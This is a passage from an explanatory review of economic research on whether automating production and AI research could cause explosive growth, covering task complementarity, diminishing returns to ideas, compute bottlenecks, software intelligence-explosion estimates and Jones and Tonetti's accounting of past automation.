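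Trammell and Korinek add that a laboratory could run many copies of its best AI researcher, whereas hiring more people has meant hiring less able ones. They cite an estimate that correcting for this decline in ability raises the ratio λ/d from a third to three-fifths, which still leaves the sum at 0.9. The ratio is much higher for computer chips and software, which the next section covers. But if research also needs data from ordinary economic activity, even a large number of brilliant machines could run short of data.

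Even without a singularity, there could be a long burst of growth. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That is about as many as the world has now. If research effort rose tenfold and λ/d were a third, technology would eventually be about 2.2 times as advanced as otherwise. This is another one-off gain, but the extra research might produce machines that can do the rest of the work. Trammell and Korinek therefore think a temporary acceleration could become permanent in practice.

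### Partial automation without weak links

When σ is below one, a fixed set of tasks that still require people is enough to prevent a singularity. When σ is above one, research can run on machines alone, so growth would explode under fairly general conditions even without further automation. Aghion and colleagues give this as one reason to assume σ is below one.

The borderline case, σ = 1, is the most interesting mathematically, because automating some of the tasks can be enough. Leaving out constants and the fixed numbers of workers and researchers, the model is

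Y = A^η K^α

dA/dt = K^a A^φ

Here α is the automated share of production, a is the automated share of research, and η is the percentage by which output rises when technology improves by 1%. That improvement raises output by η% at first, and by η/(1−α)% once people have invested in more machines, which is Zeira's multiplier again. Each 1% of extra capital then raises technology by a/(1−φ)% before diminishing returns use up the gain. One trip around the loop therefore turns a 1% improvement in technology into a further improvement of

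[η/(1−α)] × [a/(1−φ)] per cent

and growth explodes if this number is above one. If α, a and φ are all ½, it equals 2η, so growth explodes if η is above ½. At η = 1, each round is twice as large as the one before. At η = 0.4, each round is four-fifths as large, and an initial improvement of 1% adds up to about 5% in total.

The table shows how much of production machines must do for growth to explode when η is one.

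| Automated share of research (a) | φ = ½ | φ = 0 | φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 80% | Over 90% | Over 97% |
| 50% | Any | Over 50% | Over 83% |
| 100% | None needed | Any | Over 67% |

In the last column, even if research is fully automated, machines must do two-thirds of production for growth to become explosive, about twice capital's present weight. But as α approaches one, any machine contribution to research becomes enough. This result is stronger than the Type I explosion from machines that build machines, because the extra machines also speed up research.

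The condition is correct, but the proof published by Aghion and colleagues had an error in its last step. Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof. Charles Jones suspected there was a neater one and gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in December 2025. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) presents the model's proof, which replaces K and A with K^(1−α) and A^(1−φ). This removes each variable's diminishing returns from its own equation, leaving two quantities that each drive the other and equations that are easy to integrate.

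The economic assumption is harder to defend than the mathematics, because if σ is even slightly below one, a fixed degree of partial automation cannot produce a singularity.

### Weak links within research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) calculates how much these weak links matter for a laboratory with a fixed budget. The laboratory buys machines and hires people at given prices, and divides its money among tasks to make progress as fast as possible. Machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. Labour receives about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries. The examples in the table assume that σ is ½ and that machines initially do half of the tasks.

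| Change in machines | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| AI does half of the machine tasks and becomes infinitely good at them | 1.44 times |
| Machines become infinitely good at all their present tasks | 2.25 times |
| Machines take over every human task but get no better on average | 2.25 times |
| Machines become infinitely good and take over 25% of human tasks | 4 times |
| Machines become infinitely good and take over 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

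The second row uses the earlier formula for the gain after workers move to other tasks, (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ)), with s = 1/3, except that here the laboratory moves money instead of workers. As in production, the range of tasks that machines can do matters more than how well they do each one.

Research can't become ten times faster unless machines take over at least about half of the human tasks, however productive the machines are. If machines do 60% of the tasks, they must also become about 100 times as productive as they are now, while at 80%, ten times is enough. Benjamin Jones applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" imagined by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, which won't speed up research tenfold unless it can do more than half of what human researchers do.

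These figures are for the initial speed of research, and a faster start may not lead to lasting growth. With φ at −2, a 225-fold increase in research speed eventually makes technology about six times as advanced. Benjamin Jones also warns of a "double bottleneck", because the Baumol effect in the wider economy adds to the weak links within research. The figures also depend heavily on σ. The value of ½ comes from a study of how team members' abilities combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The study did not cover machines, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

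Weak links probably vary widely between fields. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, contrasts software with drugs and chips. An AI system can write, test and revise a program thousands of times without a physical experiment, but a new drug or chip must be tested physically. AI should therefore speed up software research much more than drug research, even if it is equally good at the reasoning in both.

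The same problem affects the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system improves itself faster and faster. Aghion and colleagues model this by applying the singularity equation only to cognitive tasks. If φ is positive, machine intelligence becomes infinite in finite time, but output stays finite as long as physical tasks are essential and their productivity doesn't improve much. For output to explode, the superintelligence must also raise productivity in physical tasks without limit.

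Automated research might rapidly raise productivity in some tasks, but physical laws limit progress in others. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have become modestly more efficient and face thermodynamic limits that no amount of intelligence can remove.

### More researchers or more products?

The main evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is that the number of researchers has risen enormously while growth has stayed about the same. In a rival group of models, this happens because the number of products rises along with the number of researchers. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products. If the population doubles, 2,000 researchers work on 200 products, and each product improves at the same rate as before. Firms create new products because each firm needs a monopoly on something to pay for its research. If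 automated researchers followed the same pattern, they might create many more kinds of products without raising growth much.

Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, found that if spreading researchers over more products keeps growth steady in these models, then concentrating them on fewer products should make it accelerate. Taken literally, almost all of the models imply that an economy could produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time by shrinking its range of products fast enough. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) gives a less extreme version, in which, under standard assumptions, returning permanently to the product variety of the early modern period would be worth as much as a roughly hundredfold rise in the level of income. It is hard to believe that every country and company has missed such an opportunity.

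One way to avoid this conclusion is to assume, as the economist Alwyn Young did in a 1998 model, that extra researchers on the same product soon stop helping. Trammell suggests that perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Technology would then have a maximum growth rate, and automating research could at most bring the economy up to it. If machines also did all of production, growth would still accelerate, but without a singularity. Trammell and Korinek add that the maximum might rise if better computers made it easier to divide research among many machines.

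The alternative is to accept that research has been extremely inefficient. In that case, automated researchers could make growth explode just by coordinating on a few products, even if they were no more numerous or intelligent than the human researchers of generations ago. Trammell finds this much less plausible. The 2026 working paper also calls the assumption of steep diminishing returns empirically questionable, and concludes that product variety is probably not the main reason growth has stayed steady.

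Product turnover may still be part of the explanation. In a model by Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), each firm finds its technology increasingly hard to improve until it runs out of ideas and closes. New firms, whose technologies have more room for improvement, replace it, and growth stays constant. Ideas could therefore get harder to find within every existing product but not in the economy as a whole, so we cannot determine φ from measurements of existing products alone.

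### Who would pay for the research?

The singularity models assume that people go on investing in research however fast it becomes. But a company usually pays for research because it expects to profit from the result until someone copies or improves on it. If AI can reverse-engineer a product almost immediately, the company may not have time to recover the cost. Aghion and colleagues think that a moderate threat of imitation can encourage innovation, because firms want to stay ahead, but that too much discourages it. Firms might also keep their inventions secret instead of patenting them, which would leave other researchers with less to build on.

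Faster invention has a similar effect even if nobody copies anything. Aghion and colleagues describe innovation as two steps. A new general technology arrives, and then people do the research that turns it into a product. If AI makes the first step instant, each product faces competition from the next one sooner, so human research pays less. They conclude that human research would fall to zero and growth would stop.

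The equations in their appendix imply a less extreme result. Making the first step instant reduces human research to its level in the standard one-step model, but not to zero. In the model, a firm keeps earning profits after the next general technology arrives, until people have developed a product that uses it. If human research stopped, no new product would appear and the existing one would stay profitable indefinitely, which would make it worthwhile to start research again.

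Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that growth could become explosive again if machines did the second step as well. Someone would still have to pay for the machines, though. Trammell and Korinek note that in many models of this kind, capital is already the only input to research, yet growth does not explode, because firms stop investing when innovations come too quickly to be profitable. A government or foundation that paid for research without needing a profit could avoid this limit.

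## Could automating AI research alone set off an explosion?

As the last section showed, automating research could not by itself cause a singularity if d, the strength of diminishing returns, was near three. That figure is for technology in general, but software and computer chips have improved far more for each increase in research effort. Improving them also enlarges the AI workforce that does the research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) built a model with several research sectors to find out when these two effects are enough to make growth explosive.

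### The loops between software, chips and output

Three things multiply to give the amount of AI labour. They are the efficiency of software, S, the computing power that a dollar's worth of chips provides, H, and the stock of chips, C:

AI labour = S × H × C

AI does a share f_S of software research, f_H of chip research, f_A of general research and f_Y of the work of producing goods. People do the rest, and their number is fixed.

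Suppose AI labour rises by 1%. Effort in software research rises by f_S%, which eventually makes software f_S/d_S% better before diminishing returns use up the gain. Chips improve by f_H/d_H% for the same reason. Output gains in two ways. AI workers in production add f_Y% once investment in other capital has caught up, and general research adds f_A/[(1−α)d_A]%, where α is the weight of that other capital and 1/(1−α) is Zeira's multiplier again. Higher output then pays for proportionally more chips. Each of these gains increases AI labour, so the original 1% leads to a further increase equal to their sum. Growth explodes if

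f_Y + f_S/d_S + f_H/d_H + f_A/[(1−α)d_A] > 1

Davidson and colleagues set d at about 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for general technology. With α at a third, the terms have very different sizes:

| Sector | d | Effort needed to keep the same pace after one doubling | Size of the term if AI does all the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip research | 0.2 | 1.15 times | 5 |
| Software research | 1 | 2 times | 1 |
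| General research | 3.1 | 8.6 times | 0.48 |
| Production of goods | – | – | 1 |

If AI does the same share of the work in every sector, growth explodes once that share passes about 13%. If AI automates only software and chip research, the threshold is 17% of the work in both, and if it automates only chip research, the threshold is 20%. Automating general research alone can't cause an explosion, even if AI does all of it. Fully automating software research alone exactly reaches the threshold, where progress continues at a constant rate.

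The low thresholds depend mostly on chips. If d_H were 1 instead of 0.2, the threshold for equal automation everywhere would rise from 13% to 29%, and chip research would have to be fully automated to set off an explosion by itself. The condition also doesn't show how quickly an explosion would unfold. Developers can use better software almost immediately, but using better chips requires years of manufacturing and construction, so the chip loop, the strongest in the table, may also be one of the slowest.

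### A singularity in six years

In their main simulation, Davidson and colleagues suppose that AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors. The terms then add up to 1 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.02, or about 1.32, and the model reaches a singularity within six years.

A version with only the software and chip loops helps to explain the date. When f_S and d_S both equal one, software's level cancels out of its growth rate, which is then proportional to H × C. If chips never changed, software would improve at a constant rate forever. But AI also does 5% of chip research, so a thousandfold rise in AI labour speeds up chip research by 41%, before accounting for diminishing returns. Better chips then speed up software research.

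This smaller model holds the number of chips fixed. If software efficiency initially triples each year and chip quality initially rises by 35% a year, the model reaches infinity after about eight years. It takes about five years if chip progress starts twice as fast, and about ten if software progress starts half as fast. So the simulated date is early largely because AI is already improving very quickly. Davidson and colleagues calibrated their starting point to recent trends, which depended on rapid growth in investment as well as on ideas.

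For most of those years, GDP would show little sign of an explosion, because output rises steeply only near the end. If AI does 5% of the work in production, a thousandfold rise in AI labour raises output by only about 41%, not counting any gains in general technology.

### How fast must automation be if tasks are complements?

All these thresholds assume σ equals one. If σ is lower, no fixed share of automation below 100% can sustain an explosion, but Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode if the automated share keeps rising quickly enough.

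*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software research alone, with the number of researchers and the stock of compute both fixed. In the model, AI gets more efficient at the tasks it can already do, which has the same effect as adding AI workers, and it also takes over more tasks. Neither improvement sets off an explosion by itself. If AI only gets more efficient, the tasks humans still do hold research back, and if it only takes over more tasks, the same compute has to cover more of them.

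To see how much of each the loop needs, consider how AI has progressed so far. Companies have kept up a roughly steady pace by employing more and more researchers. If hiring stopped, the loop would have to supply the missing growth in research effort itself. An explosion therefore requires

growth of efficiency > past growth of research effort

x/(1−σ) > past growth of research effort

where x is the automation rate and x/(1−σ) is the rate at which automation loosens the limit set by human tasks. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year after late 2022, a continuous rate of 0.86. At σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's main value, AI must take over at least 28% of the remaining human research tasks each year. At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy, it must take over 45%, and at σ = 0 it must take over 58%. These rates are far above the 1% a year that gave steady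 growth in the model of Aghion and colleagues.

Tadepalli estimates that AI is in fact taking over about 69% of the remaining work each year. The figure is based on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the longest task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software and the rest to more compute. In METR's set of 96 tasks, longer tasks are rarer, at a rate that implies each doubling automates 60% of the remaining work.

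This last step is the least convincing, because METR chose those tasks for a test. If actual research contains more long projects than the test does, each doubling automates less of the research. Tadepalli allows for this with a wide range, and the automation condition still holds in 85% of simulations.

The efficiency condition is met by a much smaller margin. Tadepalli puts efficiency growth at 0.92, against 0.86 for research effort, and the condition holds in 56% of simulations. Both conditions hold in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are rough and the model leaves out the compute that experiments need. The more robust result is that efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of simulations.

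### How hard are software ideas to find?

All of this depends on d for software. Economists estimate it from two growth rates. If technology improves steadily while research effort grows, the extra effort must be just offsetting the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so

d = growth of research effort / growth of technology

Bloom and colleagues found that the number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years, a continuous rate of 35% a year, while research effort grew by about 7% a year. That gives a d of 0.2. Their work is famous for showing that a doubling takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but chip density grew more than a millionfold over that period, so each doubling took only slightly more effort than the one before.

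Studies of software usually report the inverse, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If doubling research effort also doubles the pace of discovery, r is simply 1/d. Tadepalli compares estimates by several groups, including Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for language models and computer vision, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden for computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues for chess programs:

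| Field | Central r | Range | Implied d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.53 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.79 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.83 |
| AI at a fixed task (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.93 |
| Chess programs (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.2 |

For software research to cause an explosion by itself, r must be above one. Four of the five central estimates are above one, but only one of the ranges lies entirely above it. The simulated shock can cause an explosion at a lower r, because other sectors contribute. By the formula above, it does so if d_S is below about 1.5, which means r is above 0.68. Every central estimate is above 0.68, though three of the ranges extend below it.

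Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses similar evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* to argue that AI software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, which would mean that r is above one.

Both growth rates are hard to measure. One study of 231 language models found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, but with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Another estimate, based on the price of running open models that reach a fixed score on science questions, is a 3.2-fold improvement a year, with an interval of 1.5 to nearly 7.

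Research effort includes compute for experiments as well as staff. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that the total has tripled each year, about as fast as training efficiency improved, which puts r at one. This is a guess, because they don't know how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. Their rough test of current AI systems suggests that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself, though it is getting stronger.

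A more serious problem is that many algorithmic advances help only large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run contributed a factor of 2,700, and the rest contributed a factor of about 2.6 over the eleven years, or 9% a year. If only the latter part continued when compute stopped growing, r would be about 0.1, far too low for an explosion.

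That is probably too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies may have found ideas that work at large scale because they were scaling up. With fixed compute, they would have reason to look for different ideas. But nobody has observed a leading AI company doing research under that constraint for long, so the historical estimates of r may not apply to a software-only explosion.

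### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

Even if ideas are easy enough to find, researchers still have to test them, and adding AI researchers does not add compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, for example by choosing experiments more carefully.

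Let ε be the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers (distinct from σ). If ε is above one, enough researchers can make up for limited compute, and a software explosion is possible when d is below one. If ε equals one, d must be below the researchers' weight in research, which is a half if experiments have the other half. If ε is below one, compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find over time, in which case human researchers alone could have caused one.

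Whitfill and Wu estimated ε from how four companies responded to prices. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should buy much more compute per researcher when wages rise relative to its price:

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + ε × ln(wage / price of compute)

The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate of ε, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that the two are good substitutes.

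They then considered that experiments may have to grow along with the models. If so, the relevant input is the number of experiments near the size of a leading model that a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. Each such experiment became more expensive even though computation got cheaper. Measured this way, ε is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. In theory ε can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

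So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, and neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu report qualitatively similar results in their other tests, but the first estimate falls from above one to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

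Later evidence casts more doubt on that assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and other work outside final training runs, so the ratio of that compute to final training compute was closer to nine to one than to one to three. Using the wrong ratio would affect only the constant in the equation if the true ratio had stayed the same, but both estimates are biased if it changed over the decade.

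The disagreement is about whether results from small experiments hold for large models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and that better methods might make this possible in more. But some ideas may work only at a scale that is expensive to test.

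A METR experiment offers more direct evidence on what extra AI labour can do. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. This suggests steeply diminishing returns to AI labour of the current quality, though the agents' results come from one run on one problem. A better model might find ideas that the tested one would have missed however much was spent.

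### How large and how fast?

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop would be enough by itself to sustain acceleration at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are judgements rather than model outputs, but their order is plausible. Expanding chip production adds AI workers without requiring new ideas, while software progress has to overcome diminishing returns with a fixed stock of compute.

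Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how much progress might follow once AI had fully automated AI research, in another Forethought study, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress at the recent pace would fit into less than one year, but only about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. The result depends on how much full automation initially speeds up research, on r, and on how far software is from its limits. Even an r well above one gives only a short burst if software is already near those limits.

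Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year of today's progress would then take five weeks. The formula in the first section shows how much this depends on the starting pace. With φ equal to 1−d, the time until progress is ten times faster is

0.9 / [(1−d) × initial growth rate]

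If software efficiency initially triples each year, this takes 1.7 years at r = 1.9 and 4.9 years at r = 1.2. If it initially rises tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the times are 0.8 and 2.3 years.

These equations also assume that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that a singularity is impossible unless the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero. Suppose each generation of AI takes three months to build and has the square of the previous generation's ability. Starting from 10, ability rises to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. After two years it is a 1 followed by 256 zeros. This growth is faster than any exponential, but ability is still finite. Ord therefore expects the acceleration to end when developers can't make the rounds any shorter.

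Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers could save time by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but it is unclear how far a model can be improved this way. A simulated singularity in six years therefore can't be used to predict when a real one would happen, though growth could be extremely fast before delays in training and testing became the main limit.

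An explosion in AI software would not necessarily spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise output. Algorithms are easy to test, so AI could become superhuman at optimizing them while improving slowly at work where feedback is scarce or takes months. In their model, software progress then accelerates without accelerating economic growth. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, though a narrow system might also discover better ways for AI to learn, which would improve its other abilities.

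## How complementary are tasks, according to the evidence?

Other tasks limit how much fast progress in AI software can raise output in the rest of the economy, and that limit depends on σ. In the earlier example, unlimited cognitive work raised output by 19% at σ = 0.3 but more than tripled it at σ = 0.75. Economists have no direct estimate of σ for the whole economy, because nobody records how much of each task gets done or what it costs. They infer it from data such as wages, investment and spending.

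### Substitution between capital and labour

Most of the evidence concerns the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti rely on three sources. A meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues (2022) puts the mean at 0.3. Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimate 0.5 to 0.7, and Young (2025) estimates about 0.4 to 0.5.

In the task model, these figures are upper bounds on σ, because they also pick up the extra tasks that firms automate when wages rise. If w is the wage, r is the cost of renting a machine and β is the automated share, then apart from a constant

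K/L = [β/(1−β)] × (w/r)^σ

Suppose that σ is 0.3, machines do half of the tasks, and wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines. If machines keep doing the same tasks, firms use 2.9% more capital per worker. If firms also automate more tasks, raising the machines' share to 51%, they use 7.1% more capital per worker, and an economist with data only on wages, capital and labour would calculate an elasticity of 0.72.

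An upper bound below one shows that tasks are complements, but σ could be anywhere below that bound. Jones and Tonetti (2026) used 0.5 as their main value in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a set of slides from January. By March they had lowered it to 0.3, and in July Bayesian Investor gave their figure as 0.2. Only 0.2 is below all three estimates.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) also notes that most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are well below one, but finds it plausible that AI will make substitution easier. That could happen without any change in σ. If firms in the example automated two more tasks in every hundred instead of one, the measured elasticity would be 1.14, even though σ would still be 0.3.

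Newer studies look at AI itself, but they mostly measure substitution within a task. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) tracks thousands of companies' spending on online contract workers and on AI providers between 2021 and 2025, and finds that companies are replacing the workers with AI. The task model already assumes that a machine can fully replace a person within a task, so this finding doesn't help determine σ.

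Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI and Scale* that how readily AI replaces labour depends on the scale of the work. Using AI for a task often has a fixed cost, such as training or fine-tuning a model. If that costs $100,000 and the AI then saves 90 cents per item, it saves money overall only for a company that handles more than about 111,000 items. An elasticity measured at one scale may therefore not hold at another.

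### The income share of computers

Computers provide a separate check because their price has fallen so far. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, its share of income should have grown as it got cheaper. In US private business, the share of income paid to owners of computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to about 3.0%, even though computers are now everywhere. Jones and Tonetti take this as evidence that σ is below one.

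The direction of the change supports them, but we can learn little from its size about how far σ is below one. With a fixed list of computer tasks, the share is proportional to the relative price of computing raised to the power 1−σ. If that price has fallen tenfold since 2000, which is probably an underestimate, then at σ = 0.3 the share would have dropped from 4.3% to less than 0.9%. Explaining a drop to only 3.0% would take either a σ of about 0.84 or, with σ still at 0.3, about 3.5 times as many computer tasks. Computers have certainly taken on some new tasks, so σ is lower than 0.84, but nobody knows by how much.

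The share may soon rise again. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. This is spending on equipment, not income from it, but investors presumably expect to earn the money back. A rising share would not show that σ is above one, because the share also rises when computers take over new tasks quickly, as they may have done in the late 1990s.

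### Accounting for seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti use their value of σ to work out how much past growth came from automation. Their main data are official figures for US private business from 1950 to 2023. TFP grew by 1.2% a year over that period, and capital received 35% of income on average.

Jones and Tonetti begin with the effective amounts of capital and labour, BK and CL, where B and C are the productivity of each. If income shares are roughly stable, C grows about as fast as output per worker, which was 2.3% a year. TFP growth is the average of the growth rates of B and C, weighted by income shares, so B must have fallen by about 1% a year. In the task model, B falls because automation spreads the same machines over more tasks, so they treat the decline as a sign of automation rather than of capital getting worse.

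The next step is to divide up the growth of C:

growth of C ≥ people's improvement + other progress + x/(1−σ)

This holds only if the tasks that firms automate use at least as much labour, on average, as the human tasks that remain. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, which says that what is hard for people tends to be easy for machines. When tasks are complements, the ones people do slowly take up the most labour, so firms would tend to automate these tasks first. The assumption fails if machines are best at what people already do quickly. Automation would then free less labour than the formula implies, and people could have improved by more than it implies. Jones and Tonetti say future research could test the assumption.

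That leaves x, the automation rate, for which no official statistics exist. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring a team of research assistants to comb through the history of each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They had it list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could in principle do, and then estimate how far firms had automated each task in each decade. An unweighted average gives the automated share:

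| Year | Share of tasks automated in US private business |
|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% |
| 1975 | 55% |
| 2000 | 72% |
| 2023 | 81% |

The human share thus fell from 67% to 19% in 73 years, or by 1.7% a year. With σ at 0.3,

people's improvement + other progress ≤ 2.3 − 1.7/0.7 = −0.1% a year

TFP growth is this baseline plus the capital share times how much faster machines improve than people. Machines must therefore improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people (1.3/0.35, calculated with unrounded inputs).

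On these figures, people have hardly become better at any given task since 1950. Jones and Tonetti find this believable. A graduate today is probably not much better than a graduate in 1950 at writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer. (The official TFP figures already exclude the effect of longer schooling.)

### How a switch that saves nothing can matter so much

A firm automates a task when the machine and the person cost the same, say $100, so the switch itself saves nothing. If the machine's cost then falls by 3.6% a year relative to the person's, the task costs $70 after ten years, $49 after twenty and $17 after fifty. Growth accounting attributes the whole saving to better machines, but the firm would have saved nothing if it had kept using people.

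Jones and Tonetti compare this with the founding of companies such as Apple and Google. New companies add very little to growth in their first year, but over all their years in business, companies founded since 1900 account for nearly all of it.

To measure the full contribution of automation, Jones and Tonetti imagine that machines had kept improving at the same rate but took on no new tasks after a certain year. Tasks already automated would have become so cheap that people spent almost nothing on them. In private business, the capital share would have fallen to almost zero by 2023 instead of reaching 42%. The machines' advantage would have applied to an ever smaller part of the economy, so TFP growth would have been about one percentage point a year lower.

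| Sector | Automation frozen in | Automation rate (x) | Machines' advantage, at least | TFP growth | TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 1.2% | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 2.0% | 3.2 points | 3.3% | 28% |
| Computers | 1987 | 4.2% | 9.5 points | 12.8% | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 1.7% | 57% |
| Retail | 1987 | 1.6% | 8.5 points | 1.7% | 50% |
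| Software | 1987 | 3.2% | 3.8 points | 1.8% | 50% |

Private business loses the most, mainly because its freeze starts in 1950, so the losses have longer to accumulate than in the industries where the freeze starts in 1987. Agriculture loses less despite its early freeze because capital earns a much larger share of income there.

The calculation also assumes that inventors would have kept improving machines just as fast. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research would probably have changed direction. If inventors had put more effort into helping people work faster, for example, the loss would have been smaller.

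### What if the automation rate is wrong?

The results for private business change a great deal with σ and x:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, x halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's improvement and other progress, at most | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' advantage, at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| TFP growth lost, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | Not given |

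(A loss of 134% means that TFP would have fallen.)

The last column is the most worrying case. If ChatGPT's automation rate is twice the true one, automation explains only 1.2 points of the growth in C, which leaves up to 1.1 points for people and other progress. That is nearly all of TFP growth, so the accounting no longer shows that machines improved much faster than people. In software, the lower bound on machines' advantage falls to −1.0. Machines could still have improved much faster, since these are only bounds.

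An error of that size is quite possible. If x were halved, the share of tasks done by machines would have risen from 33% in 1950 to 64% in 2023, instead of 81%, and it would be hard to tell from general knowledge which figure was closer. ChatGPT's figure may well be too high, because the instructions for the car industry cover only tasks that already existed in 1950, which leaves out human work that has appeared since, such as maintaining robots. The same instructions refer to "the fraction of farms" that have automated each task, apparently a leftover from the version for agriculture. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They also used Google's Gemini as a check.

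The results in the January slides, which set σ at 0.5, look more robust. Halving x still leaves machines with an advantage of 1.2 points a year, and freezing automation still removes 45% of TFP growth. Setting σ to zero without changing x gives the same figures, because the bounds depend on x and σ only through x/(1−σ). By lowering σ to 0.3, Jones and Tonetti made their results more sensitive to errors in the automation rate.

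The same formula gives some independent evidence that σ is low. If people and other technology did not get worse after 1950, x/(1−σ) can't have been more than about 2.3% a year. With x at 1.7%, σ is at most 0.26. At σ = 0.75, the baseline would have had to decline by 4.3% a year for seven decades, which is hard to believe. But this argument depends on the same assumption about expensive tasks and the same estimates from ChatGPT. If x is half as large, σ could be as high as 0.63.

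### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) asks what the data should look like if a singularity were approaching. It argues that the answer depends on whether information can substitute for everything else, which the paper calls "stuff". If consumers treat the two as complements, the Baumol effect holds growth down. If consumers treat them as substitutes, spending moves to information and growth speeds up, but only to the rate at which information improves. Growth can rise without limit only if information substitutes for other inputs in production.

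Nordhaus used American data on 89 categories of consumption from 1929 to 2012. If the categories were substitutes, people should have spent a growing share of their money on those that became relatively cheap. Instead, that share generally fell. This evidence bears more directly on σ than the studies of capital and labour do, because it compares the things that tasks produce. But the inference depends on the assumption that prices changed only because of technology. If Americans wanted more health care as they grew richer, and their demand pushed up its price, spending and prices would have risen together whatever the elasticity.

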